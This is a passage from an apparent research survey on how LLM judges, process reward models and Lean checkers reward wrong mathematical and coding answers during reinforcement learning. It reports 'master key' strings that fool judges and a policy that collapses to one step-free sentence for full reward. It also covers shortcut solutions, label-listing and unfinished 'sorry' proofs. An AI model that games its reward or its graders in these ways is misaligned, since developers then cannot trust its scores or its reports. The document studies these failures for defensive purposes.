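The deletion experiment shows that including the question raises the false positive rate, but it doesn't show how. Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges tend to solve the problem themselves, which they can't do without the question. Such a judge compares its own answer with the reference, instead of the policy's response, and outputs YES when the two match. The researchers had seen Claude Sonnet 4 do this in some cases.

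If that is the cause, a judge should accept more empty responses on problems that it can solve. The results for immediate verdicts only partly fit this prediction. Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o both accepted more empty responses on GSM8K, the easiest of the three mathematics datasets, than on AIME, the hardest. But Claude Sonnet 4 accepted fewer on GSM8K (4.7%) than on AIME (28.2%), and Llama 3 70B accepted 89% on AIME, where a model of its generation could solve a far smaller share of the problems.

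The pattern is much clearer when judges write out their reasoning first. Zhao and colleagues told four judges to think step by step, collected five verdicts for each response and used the majority verdict. Each cell of the table gives the average FPR for a single immediate verdict, followed by the average FPR with reasoning and voting.

| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8% → 87.6% | 22.1% → 51.6% | 3.9% → 4.2% |
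| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6% → 95.5% | 78.7% → 81.0% | 54.0% → 38.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.1% → 77.9% | 85.6% → 42.5% | 82.0% → 7.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 83.4% → 96.7% | 87.7% → 82.8% | 89.1% → 57.4% |

With reasoning, all four judges accepted empty responses most often on the easiest problems and least often on the hardest. They would show this pattern if they were solving the problems and comparing their own answers with the reference. The evidence is indirect because the experiment did not test which problems each judge could solve, and the datasets differ in more than difficulty.

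Judges may also fill in the missing answer from the reference. Huang and colleagues show an example in which the reference answer was 0.3 and the policy's whole answer was "{". R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B accepted it, with reasoning that treated "{" as a set containing only 0.3 and the set as equivalent to the number. In another example, the answer was a long random string. The judge's reasoning copied out the string and stopped, and the judge then marked it as equivalent to 2,039,191. The first failure doesn't depend on the judge solving the problem, so removing the question from the judge's input might not prevent it.

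### Reasoning and repeated votes

Asking a judge to reason before its verdict has mixed results when the judge has a reference answer, although earlier work had found that it helped judges without one. It made Qwen2.5-7B nearly seven times as likely to accept an empty response on GSM8K, but cut Llama 3 8B's rate on AIME by a factor of ten. Outside mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B's rate on the Multi-subject questions fell from 51.4% to 5.3%, while Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 9.0% to 34.6%.

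Zhao and colleagues always tested reasoning together with voting, so their experiment can't separate the two effects. Simple arithmetic suggests that voting contributed little. Suppose a judge accepts a certain wrong answer with probability a each time, independently. The probability that at least three of five verdicts accept it is

10a³(1−a)² + 5a⁴(1−a) + a⁵

For a = 0.3 this is about 0.16, and for a = 0.7 it is about 0.84. Voting therefore makes an error less frequent if the judge makes it less than half the time, and more frequent if the judge makes it more than half the time, as with master keys that it accepts on most attempts. The experiment also used a sampling temperature of 0.2, which leaves little randomness, so the five verdicts would often have been the same.

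### Larger judges and specialized judges

Whether a larger judge is safer depends on the prompt. Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with the question included in the prompt. The smallest model had the lowest false positive rate, but it was useless as a judge because its verdicts barely agreed with GPT-4o's on ordinary answers. The rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion, so the researchers recommend medium-sized judges.

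Huang and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 models were mostly less vulnerable when they judged answers without seeing the question. The average FPR was 6.2% at 1.5 billion parameters, 3.7% at 7 billion, 2.2% at 14 billion, 2.6% at 32 billion and 1.2% at 72 billion. The 72-billion model was about five times as vulnerable as the 7-billion one in the first study, but only a third as vulnerable in Huang and colleagues' study. Zhao and colleagues' deletion experiment shows the same reversal on MATH, with the larger model going from much worse than the smaller one to somewhat better.

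Zhao and colleagues explain the stages of their curve by suggesting that the smallest model compares text literally, the next two accept anything loosely similar, the medium ones compare carefully, and the largest solve the problem themselves. Only the last explanation has any experimental support, which comes from the deletion experiment.

Averages can also obscure high false positive rates at particular model sizes. Qwen2.5-32B accepted 16.6% of the responses that claimed to explain why the answer was correct, while the 14- and 72-billion-parameter models accepted none. Specializing in mathematics made a bigger difference than size did. Qwen2.5-Math-72B had an average false positive rate of 12.0%, ten times that of the general model of the same size. Choosing a judge for its mathematical ability could therefore make training more likely to reward wrong answers.

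### Judges that give the verdict directly

The xVerify models stand out in Huang and colleagues' results because they accepted almost no wrong answers, even though their prompt included the question. Including the question therefore doesn't make every judge vulnerable. The xVerify models are discriminative verifiers, which output "Correct" or "Incorrect" directly, while generative verifiers write text, usually reasoning, before giving a verdict.

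Huang and colleagues offer two reasons for this. A discriminative verifier produces no intermediate text that a misleading response could steer, and training it only to classify answers as correct or incorrect may teach it to ignore superficial features. They did not test the two reasons separately, but the first does not seem to fully explain the result, because Zhao and colleagues' general-purpose judges also answered YES or NO immediately, and Llama 3 70B still accepted 81% of the master keys.

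Training is the more plausible cause. Multi-sub RM, a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on 160,000 labelled verdicts, also gives its verdict directly. It accepted 1.1% of the master keys, while Qwen2.5-7B itself accepted 12.6%. Zhao and colleagues reduced the rate to 0.1% by adding opening sentences labelled as rejected to the same training data. Fine-tuning alone doesn't guarantee protection, as General-Verifier and R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B show, though both of those reason before giving a verdict. Fine-tuned judges that give their verdict directly look safest so far. But the judges also differ in size, base model and training data, so a fair test would use the same examples to train one model to reason first and a copy of it to give its verdict directly.

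### How high the rate can go

Testing a judge on a short list of responses gives only a lower bound on how often it might accept a wrong answer. To look for an upper bound, Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, assembled large pools of short strings and counted a judge as fooled on a problem if any string in the pool changed its verdict from NO to YES. On this measure, the false positive rate was above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of six general-purpose judges and four datasets.

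The share of problems on which at least one string fools the judge grows with the size of the pool. The pool for Llama 3.3 70B on MATH had 936 strings. If each string worked independently on just 0.5% of problems, at least one would still work on 99% of them. The actual median string fooled the judge on 30% of problems by itself. Some of the strings are ordinary text. The word "Okay," alone was enough on 50% to 87% of problems, depending on the dataset.

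In these tests, the string replaced the whole response. When Li and colleagues instead added the strings to a real but wrong solution, the average FPR was 58.1% for Omni-Judge, 27.5% for Llama 3.2 3B and at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges. This second test may be closer to early training, when most of a policy's answers still contain an attempt at the problem.

Li and colleagues also ran the ten master keys on newer judges, again measuring the share of problems on which at least one key worked. Across datasets, this share ranged from 79% to 98% for Qwen3-30B, from 42% to 92% for Gemma 3 4B, and from 33% to 99% for Llama 3.3 70B. These figures can't be compared with the averages in the first table, because a judge that accepts each key on a different tenth of the problems would average 10% there but score 100% here.

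Li and colleagues' results for General-Verifier conflict with those of Zhao and colleagues. In their tests, it accepted at least one master key on at most 0.02% of problems, whereas a single key had worked on 87% of AIME problems in the earlier study. Li and colleagues took the verdict from the first word of the judge's output, but this model normally reasons first, which may explain the difference. An FPR therefore depends on the judge, its instructions and how its verdict is read, so a developer has to measure it in the exact set-up that training will use.

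### Judges released in 2026

Lyu and colleagues audited two newer open models from the Qwen series. They chose one response from each of Huang and colleagues' 13 types, added "Thought process:" as a fourteenth, and tested each response on the same 471 problems. They used Huang and colleagues' instructions for general-purpose models, which left out the question and included a warning about nonsense. Both models ran with their reasoning mode switched off.

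| Response | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| "{" | 84.7% | 0% |
| "Thought process:" | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| A notice posing as a system message | 0.6% | 0% |
| "True" | 0% or close to it | 0.4% |

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rejects almost everything except one symbol, which it accepts on more than 80% of problems. Qwen3.8-27B accepts almost none of the 14. Newer judges can evidently be much more robust, but neither a recent release date nor omitting the question guarantees this. The audit covers only two models from one developer, so other 2026 judges could be better or worse.

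Averaging acceptance rates over a category of responses could easily have hidden the flaw in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Huang and colleagues grouped "{" with several other single symbols and found that Qwen2.5-7B accepted 8.3% of the responses in that category. When Lyu and colleagues tested "{" alone on the same judge with the same instructions, the judge accepted it on 69% of problems. If a category contains six equally common symbols and the judge accepts only one of them, a 69% rate for that symbol becomes an average of less than 12% for the category. Across all the judges Lyu and colleagues audited, the rate for a single response differed from its category's average by up to 67 percentage points.

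## Judging proofs and reasoning steps without an answer key

Without a reference answer, a judge has to read the argument and find any mistakes in it. Judges have to check proofs this way because proofs have no final answer to compare, and a correct proof may look nothing like the one in the textbook.

A judge that checks for an argument should reject a response that consists only of a colon. A wrong proof is harder to catch because it may be sound for thirty lines and fail in the thirty-first, and a judge that misses that line has no reason to reject the proof.

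### Stronger models make errors that are harder to find

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had each of 15 language models solve problems and then judge the solutions of all 15 without the reference answers. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B's FPR was 32% on wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% on those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B, given the same instructions for both.

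The comparison covered only problems that every model got wrong at least once. Another language model searched the solutions for surface errors, such as self-contradictions, and found fewer in the stronger models' work. In the examples the researchers examined, a strong model would make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. Wrong reference answers may also explain part of the gap, because they cause some correct solutions to be counted as errors. These make up a larger share of a strong model's errors because it makes fewer real ones.

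This experiment gives a reason to expect a judge to get worse during a training run, but it doesn't show that happening, because it didn't involve training a policy. Suppose training raises a policy's accuracy from 20% to 50%, and the judge accepts every correct answer. If the FPR stayed at 32%, the share of rewards that go to wrong answers would fall from 56% to 24%. If the FPR rose from 32% to 83% during training, that share would only fall to 45%.

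Problem difficulty mostly affected how often judges rejected correct solutions. Gupta and Joshi cite rates from this study of 49.0% for the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% for the easiest. Zhou and colleagues found that judges tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, which fails when their own solution is wrong. As judges became more capable, their balanced accuracy on hard mathematics problems levelled off at around 65%, and on strong models' solutions GPT-4o filtered out errors little better than Qwen2.5-7B did.

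### How a process reward model scores a solution

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution separately. In principle, this lets training penalize the step that went wrong, whereas GRPO normally gives every word of an answer the same advantage.

Training a PRM requires a label for every step, which is far more expensive than labelling only final answers (*A Survey of Process Reward Models*, 2025). People can label the steps by hand, but Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a widely used collection, are wrong. A cheaper method cuts a solution off after each step, has a model finish it several times, and uses the share of completions that reach the right answer as the step's label. This measures the chance of success from that point, which is not quite the same as whether the step is correct. A wrong step gets a good label if the model usually recovers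 from it or often reaches the right answer by unsound reasoning.

To train a policy with GRPO in the usual way, developers have to combine the step scores r₁, …, rₙ into one reward R. There are three common rules:

- the last score: R = rₙ
- the lowest score: R = min(r₁, …, rₙ)
- the product: R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

The last step's score suits a PRM that estimates the chance of eventual success, because that estimate already reflects the earlier steps. The lowest step score suits a PRM that detects the first error, because one bad step should be enough to reject the solution.

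When step scores lie between 0 and 1, adding a step can never raise their minimum or their product. If every step scores 0.95, the product is 0.60 after 10 steps and 0.36 after 20. A policy can therefore raise its reward by writing fewer steps, and the response least likely to lose reward may be one sentence that makes no mathematical claim.

PRMs also respond to changes that don't affect correctness. *EST-PRM* (2026) made such changes to 4,687 solutions and scored them with five public models. Math-Shepherd and Skywork-PRM were most sensitive to position, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and DeepSeek-PRM were most sensitive to inflating the number of steps.

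### Training a policy on step scores

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on 2024 AIME problems, using only a PRM's scores as the reward. They did this once with Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, using the last step score, and once with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, using the lowest step score.

With the Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. The policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. Every response had become "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no error, so a PRM that detects errors has nothing to penalize. It is also almost identical to one of the master keys that fool judges that have a reference answer.

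Gupta and Joshi's survey reports that 43% of one policy's reward gain disappeared when its responses were reworded. In this test of the Skywork run, which used problems from the 2025 AIME, the average reward rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after it. It fell to 0.472 when the researchers reworded the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics, a loss of 0.169 from the total gain of 0.395.

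The policy solved so few problems that the other 57% is not evidence of better mathematics. The PRM may also have been rewarding the solutions' length and division into steps, which rewording leaves largely intact. The rewording itself probably did little to lower the score, because rephrasing ordinary solutions changed the scores of a larger Skywork PRM by only 0.02 on average. That result also shows the limits of testing on ordinary solutions, since it had suggested that style barely affected the PRM's scores.

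A direct attack also made the Qwen PRM look more robust than it was. Tiwari and colleagues searched for strings of up to 100 tokens (words or word fragments) that raised the scores of flawed solutions. On eight new solutions, the best string raised the small Skywork PRM's average score from 0.305 to 0.924, but slightly lowered the Qwen PRM's. Yet training defeated the Qwen PRM faster, probably because added text can't raise the minimum step score while the flawed step remains, but a policy can leave that step out.

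The survey's other result, a drop in GSM8K accuracy from 71.11% to 31.16%, comes from *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026). These are the final accuracies of two separate runs, not the start and end of one. The run that used a rule-based checker of final answers ended at 71.11%, and the run that used the product of step scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B ended at 31.16%. A third run used that model only for problems on which every sampled answer failed the rule-based check.

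| Policy size | Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Rule-based check | 71.11% | 39.80% |
| 1.5 billion | PRM | 31.16% | 14.20% |
| 1.5 billion | Rule-based check, with PRM as fallback | 71.00% | 39.60% |
| 7 billion | Rule-based check | 92.33% | 61.67% |
| 7 billion | PRM | 92.00% | 61.00% |

Only the smaller policy collapsed. The larger one did about as well with the PRM as with the rule, so a PRM reward doesn't always cause a collapse. Why size mattered is unclear, and the table reports a single figure for each set-up.

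A second PRM, Math-Shepherd, which was not used in training, exposed the hacking. On a set of hard problems, the policy trained on the Qwen PRM's scores averaged 0.51 from that PRM but only 0.03 from Math-Shepherd, and under 2% of its answers were correct. Agrawal and colleagues also found that the Qwen PRM's scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500 but much less well on harder problems. The rule-based check most often rejects every answer on those harder problems, so a fallback PRM would be used mostly where it is least reliable.

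### How often judges accept flawed proofs

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) observed in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers often accepted proofs with obvious logical flaws, but they gave no rate. Studies from 2026 allow an estimate. Grayzel (2026) compared five judges with expert graders on olympiad proofs written by language models in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*. Each judge got the problem, a reference proof and the proof to grade. A proof needed at least 6 out of 7 points to pass. The error rates below are calculated from the paper's precision, recall and related scores.

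| Judge | Flawed proofs accepted | Sound proofs rejected | Share of rewards undeserved if the policy is right 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17% | 7% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (default setting) | 20% | 5% | 80% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 18% | 11% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10% | 19% | 69% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 28% | 5% | 85% |

The first two judges graded 200 proofs and the others 1,000, so small differences between the two groups mean little. Some of the false positives were nearly correct proofs, since a proof counts as one if the expert gave it 5 points and the judge gave it 6. Even so, these rates are much higher than Qwen2.5-7B's rate of roughly 2% on ordinary wrong answers when it had the reference answer. A reference proof helps less than a reference answer because the judge still has to decide whether a different argument works.

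*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested judges without a reference proof and counted only a perfect score as correct. Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on a low reasoning setting, so their false positive rates were at most about 47% and 25%. The smaller models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than the frontier models did, but rejected sound ones about equally often. In Grayzel's tests, where judges had a reference proof, the best cheap models matched the frontier ones. The reference may have let the cheap models skip work they do badly, though the two studies also differ in their proofs and pass marks.

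Naik and colleagues found two recurring failures when they read the judges' reasoning. In one, the judge repeated the flawed argument and approved it. In the other, the judge identified a missing justification, supplied its own, and accepted the proof as if the policy had written that justification. The second failure is similar to how judges with a reference answer sometimes fill in an answer that the response never gave.

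A strict step-by-step prompt brought the acceptance of flawed proofs close to zero for most models, but it also led them to reject many sound ones. Because judges tend to repair proofs, another prompt asked what would have to change in a proof and told the judge to reject any that needed a repair. In an automated search, GPT-OSS-120B identified 137 of 140 known errors with 12 such prompts together, compared with 108 with the strictest single prompt. The search had used these same 140 proofs, so the model can recognize such errors but may not find as many in new proofs.

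Judges may also wrongly assume that the statement to be proved is true. *QEDBENCH* (2026) describes a university-level task that asked for a proof of a false statement. Some models made up false algebraic properties to complete the proof, and nearly every frontier judge gave these proofs 0.9 out of 1. In another task, half of the statement was false. When some models found a counterexample, judges took marks off for not proving what the task had asked for. Training on such verdicts would give a policy little reward for pointing out that a statement is false.

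Agreement on average scores can hide disagreement about individual proofs. In *GTBench* (2026), a benchmark of graph theory proofs, an LLM judge marked 82% of GPT-5's proofs correct and human experts marked 81% correct. But across models, the judge's agreement with two of the experts on individual proofs was mostly moderate. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.48 to 0.64.

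### Checking the verifier's criticisms

DeepSeekMath-V2 is a language model trained to write proofs and to judge them without a reference. Experts first scored a set of proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if they were fundamentally flawed. The verifier had to list the problems in each proof and predict the expert's score. Its reward was 1 − |predicted score − expert score| if its output had the right format.

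Under this reward, a verifier can still get full credit for correctly predicting a score of 0 while listing errors that don't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on expert ratings of the verifier's analyses. It checks whether the listed problems exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score backed by nonexistent errors no longer received the full reward.

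The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its accuracy at predicting scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier gave those ratings, so they are not an independent measure. They also measure the quality of the verifier's criticisms, not its false positive rate. Checking a criticism can show that the verifier made up an error, but not that it missed one.

To catch missed errors, the developers ran the verifier many times on the same proof. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of finding a certain error, 64 attempts would all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. Repetition wouldn't help, though, with an error the verifier could never recognize. The meta-verifier then filtered out invalid criticisms. A proof got a low score only if enough analyses with valid criticisms supported that score, and a score of 1 only if no valid criticism turned up. The developers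 sent the remaining proofs to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and according to Shao and colleagues its labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

The policy had to write a proof and then assess it. The proof's score counted for 76% of the reward and the assessment for 24%. If the verifier gave a proof 0, a policy that had called it correct earned nothing, but one that had accurately described its flaws earned 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earned 1, but a flawed proof that the verifier accepted also earned 1 if the policy called it correct and the assessment passed the meta-verifier's check. The scheme therefore rewards the policy for admitting errors only when the verifier finds them.

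With extensive search, the finished system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition. Mathematical experts graded these proofs, so the scores don't depend on the verifier used in training.

A much smaller model also improved without obvious hacking. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on scores from GPT-OSS-20B, which graded each proof against a marking scheme for the problem. Reinforcement learning raised the policy's score on ProofBench from 33.3% to 44.9%, but its score on IMO-ProofBench by only half a point. Gemini 3 Pro graded both tests. The policy's accuracy on olympiad problems with checkable final answers rose from 57.5% to 67.5%, which is better evidence of improvement because it had not trained on such problems.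 An experienced evaluator on the team read a sample of its proofs and found no clear sign of reward hacking, though Gemini's grades were occasionally slightly higher than the evaluator's.

### What a Lean proof guarantees

Lean is a programming language in which people and models can write mathematical statements and proofs for a computer to check. A small program called the kernel checks whether the finished proof follows logical rules, so eloquent wording doesn't help an invalid argument pass. In *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), stresses that other programs can check an exported proof independently.

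*Leanabell-Prover* (2025) uses this check as a training reward. The policy writes 32 proofs for each theorem, and a proof earns the reward only if Lean accepts all of it. Lean can also replace a learned process reward model. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) gives a separate reward for each tactic, a command that carries out part of a proof, based on whether Lean finds it locally sound. A sound tactic may still leave other parts of the theorem unproved, so the method also keeps a reward for the complete proof.

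The training software can still misread Lean's output. For example, Lean allows the word "sorry" in place of a missing proof and compiles the file with a warning. Rewarding every file that compiles would reward unfinished proofs. The server used in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) reports uses of "sorry" separately, and the paper argues for auditing proofs at the kernel level.

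A more basic problem is that Lean checks a proof against the formal statement, which may not match the intended problem. If a translation accidentally assumes that a number is both greater than 2 and less than 1, any conclusion follows, and a valid proof may take one line. Smaller slips can also change the meaning of a formula copied from a textbook. For example, 3 − 5 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers.

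Such mistakes are common enough to matter. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks by Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman that reported 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven. Some statements were trivially true and others were impossible to prove. The survey also cites a system that translates answers into Lean and then tries to prove them. Its precision was 84.5%, so 15.5% of the answers it accepted were wrong. Mistranslation is the most likely cause, because Lean's kernel accepts a valid proof of the wrong statement. The statement is therefore the main thing left to check, and one careful check covers every proof the policy writes for that problem.

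### Correct answers by shortcuts

The "miracle steps" described earlier earn a final-answer reward without a valid derivation. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) measures a broader category called solution hacking, in which a solution reaches the correct answer but replaces an essential step with a shortcut, such as guessing a formula, extending a pattern from a few cases or searching numerically.

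Shortcuts became more common as problems got harder, rising from 2.2% on common mathematics problems to 28.3% on olympiad problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. They accounted for 8.2% to 44.1% of correct answers, depending on the model. Excluding them can change which model scores higher. GPT-5.5 answered 48.1% of the questions correctly and Kimi-K3 46.9%, but without shortcuts their scores were 38.0% and 41.7%.

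Ren and colleagues used language models to make these classifications and checked them against 300 solutions labelled by experts with doctorates in the relevant fields. The automatic judge found 61% of the shortcuts the experts identified. The researchers conclude that the frequencies they report are lower bounds. But their figures also imply that the experts labelled about a third of the solutions the judge flagged as legitimate, so the true frequencies could be lower or higher than reported.

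The shortcut category also includes some conclusive arguments. In one problem, the model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It estimated their size, tested nearby numbers and found six primes with the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it avoids the intended derivation. But a number has only one prime factorization, so these six primes must be the correct ones.

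Other shortcuts don't carry over to new cases. Gupta and Joshi describe a benchmark in which models must infer a general rule from examples, but the checker tests only the labels that the rule assigns to those examples. Models trained with RLVR often listed the labels one by one instead of finding a rule, and one model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks. Such a list passes the check but gives no label for examples not on it.

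## What random judging errors do to learning

Suppose a judge makes mistakes at random, so its chance of accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a correct one doesn't depend on what the answer looks like. A policy can't learn to cause these errors, because nothing it writes makes them more likely, but they still weaken the training signal.

### The gap between correct and wrong answers

A correct answer earns a reward of 1 unless the judge wrongly rejects it, so its average reward is 1 − FNR, where FNR is the false negative rate. A wrong answer earns 1 only if the judge wrongly accepts it, so its average reward is the FPR. The difference between the two averages is

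J = 1 − FPR − FNR

Youden's J is the share of correct answers a judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. It equals 1 for an error-free judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. It is negative if the judge accepts a larger share of wrong answers than of correct ones.

One LLM verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on MATH-500. Correct answers therefore receive an average reward of 0.838 and wrong ones 0.336, so J, the difference, is about 0.50. The errors halve the gap, but correct answers still receive more reward on average.

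This is consistent with the earlier calculation that about 88% of this judge's rewards would go to wrong answers if the policy got 5% of them right, because GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, which would be about 0.36. On average, a correct answer receives far more than that, and a wrong one slightly less. Every batch still reinforces some wrong answers, but when the errors are random, those answers have nothing in common. Over many batches, the updates against other wrong answers therefore outweigh the updates that favour them.

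### An equation for the share of wrong answers

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this gap into an equation for p, the share of the policy's answers to a given problem that are wrong:

dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards in a large group. The judge accepts a share q = 1 − FNR − Jp of the answers, so σ = √(q(1 − q)). The ratio J/σ is the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong answers. The last factor slows learning when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. If the policy never answers correctly, p stays at 1 because there are no correct answers to reinforce.

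Everything in the equation except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J decides the direction:

- If J is above zero, the share of wrong answers falls towards 0.
- If J is zero, it drifts without any trend.
- If J is below zero, it rises towards 1.

As long as J is positive, random errors change the rate of learning but not where it ends. Rad and colleagues also extend the equation to problems with several correct methods and several kinds of wrong answer. When J is positive, the correct method that was most common at the start crowds out the others, while the wrong answers spread out evenly across kinds, provided the judge accepts every kind equally often.

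### Why speed is not proportional to J

Rad and colleagues estimate that training with J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with an error-free judge. The factor of two would be exact if σ stayed the same, but random errors usually increase it. On a problem that the policy solves 5% of the time, an error-free judge gives nearly every answer a 0, so σ is small and the rare correct answer gets a very large advantage. A judge that also accepts a third of the wrong answers spreads the rewards out far more, and dividing by the larger σ shrinks that advantage.

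El Mansouri and colleagues show that random errors multiply the average GRPO update by J × σ_clean/σ_noisy. The table applies this factor to the example judge and to two others with the same J.

| Share of answers that are correct | FPR 33.6%, FNR 16.2% | FPR 50%, FNR 0% | FPR 0%, FNR 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 22% | 70% |
| 20% | 40% | 41% | 67% |
| 50% | 51% | 58% | 58% |
| 80% | 46% | 67% | 41% |
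| 95% | 28% | 70% | 22% |

Each figure is the size of the average update relative to its size with an error-free judge. For the example judge, this ratio is about half only when the policy gets around half its answers right. Integrating Rad and colleagues' equation shows that raising a problem's solve rate from 5% to 95% would take about 2.7 times as many steps with this judge as with an error-free one.

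The last two columns also show why false positives tend to do more harm than false negatives at equal J. On hard problems, a judge that makes only false negatives misses half of the correct answers, but everything it accepts is correct and stands out from the group. A judge that makes only false positives accepts every correct answer along with half of the wrong ones, so a correct answer hardly stands out. False negatives become more harmful once the policy gets most answers right. Developers mostly train on problems that the policy often fails, so false positives are usually the more harmful error. False positives also cause updates on problems that the policy never solves. When the errors are random, these updates cancel out on average but still add noise.

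### The test on code

To test the equation, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They checked each program by running it against a set of tests, then flipped verdicts at random to produce chosen error rates. Each run lasted 1,410 steps, with eight answers per problem and no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The table gives accuracy on 594 other problems, averaged over five runs. Accuracy before training was about 12.8%.

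| FPR | FNR | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Learning changed direction where the equation predicts. The collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly severe for a value so close to zero. Rad and colleagues suspect that the policy's answers grew longer as it got worse. The training software gives answers over the length limit a reward of 0 even if they are correct, so longer answers would have lowered J further.

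Of the two judges with J = 0.3, the one without false positives did better by 1.4 points. Rad and colleagues link this to how quickly the last wrong answers disappear late in training, but that part of their theory predicts faster progress for the judge without false negatives, which did worse. The standard deviation is a better explanation, because at the starting accuracy of 12.8% it makes the average update about 2.3 times as large for the judge without false positives.

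The noisy runs were still behind when training stopped, so the experiment supports the claim about direction more than the claim that all runs with positive J end in the same place. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tests the second claim on GSM8K with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. It adds random errors and tries to offset them by sampling more answers per problem, but the gap in accuracy persists. This counts against Rad and colleagues' suggestion that extra samples would compensate for noise. It is weaker evidence about the equation itself, which doesn't include the number of answers per problem. Sampling more answers makes each update less erratic, but under the equation, noisy runs need more updates to catch up.

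### How much noise training tolerates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, report much smaller losses. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each, and the reward was the share of tests that a program passed. They selected groups of answers at random, with a fixed probability, and inverted every test result in the selected groups. Without noise, the average score late in training was 0.890. The score was within 0.01 of that at inversion rates up to 20%, 0.02 lower at 30% and substantially lower at 40%. With only 90 validation problems and three to six runs per setting, the true loss at 20% could be as large as 0.029.

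Inverting a whole group is a mild form of noise. It reverses the sign of every advantage without changing its size, so if it happens with probability e, the average update is 1 − 2e times the clean one. Errors on individual answers also scramble the order of answers within the group. Plesner and colleagues compared four kinds of error, each at a rate of 10%. The table gives each run's best score.

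| What each error inverts | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no errors) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for a whole group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's results for a whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All results for one answer | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| A single test result | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs. Even so, errors on single answers or single results lowered scores by 0.030 to 0.046, several times as much as most of the group-wide errors. LLM judges read answers one at a time, so their errors are probably more like those in the last two rows, and the 20% figure is a poor guide to how many mistakes a judge can make.

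Part of the improvement in the noisy runs also did not depend on the tests. The researchers penalized answers without a properly marked block of code and never inverted that penalty. Before training, Qwen3 8B scored only 0.487, partly because it often ran out of space before finishing, and it could learn to fix that however unreliable the test results were.

Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with LLM judges that predicted each result. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the results they should have accepted, but a smaller share of the 4-billion judge's acceptances were correct. With that judge, the policy's real score peaked early and then fell while its reward kept rising. Random errors with a positive J shouldn't produce that pattern, but errors that the policy can learn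 to trigger would. Each judge had only one run, and Plesner and colleagues don't claim to have identified the cause.

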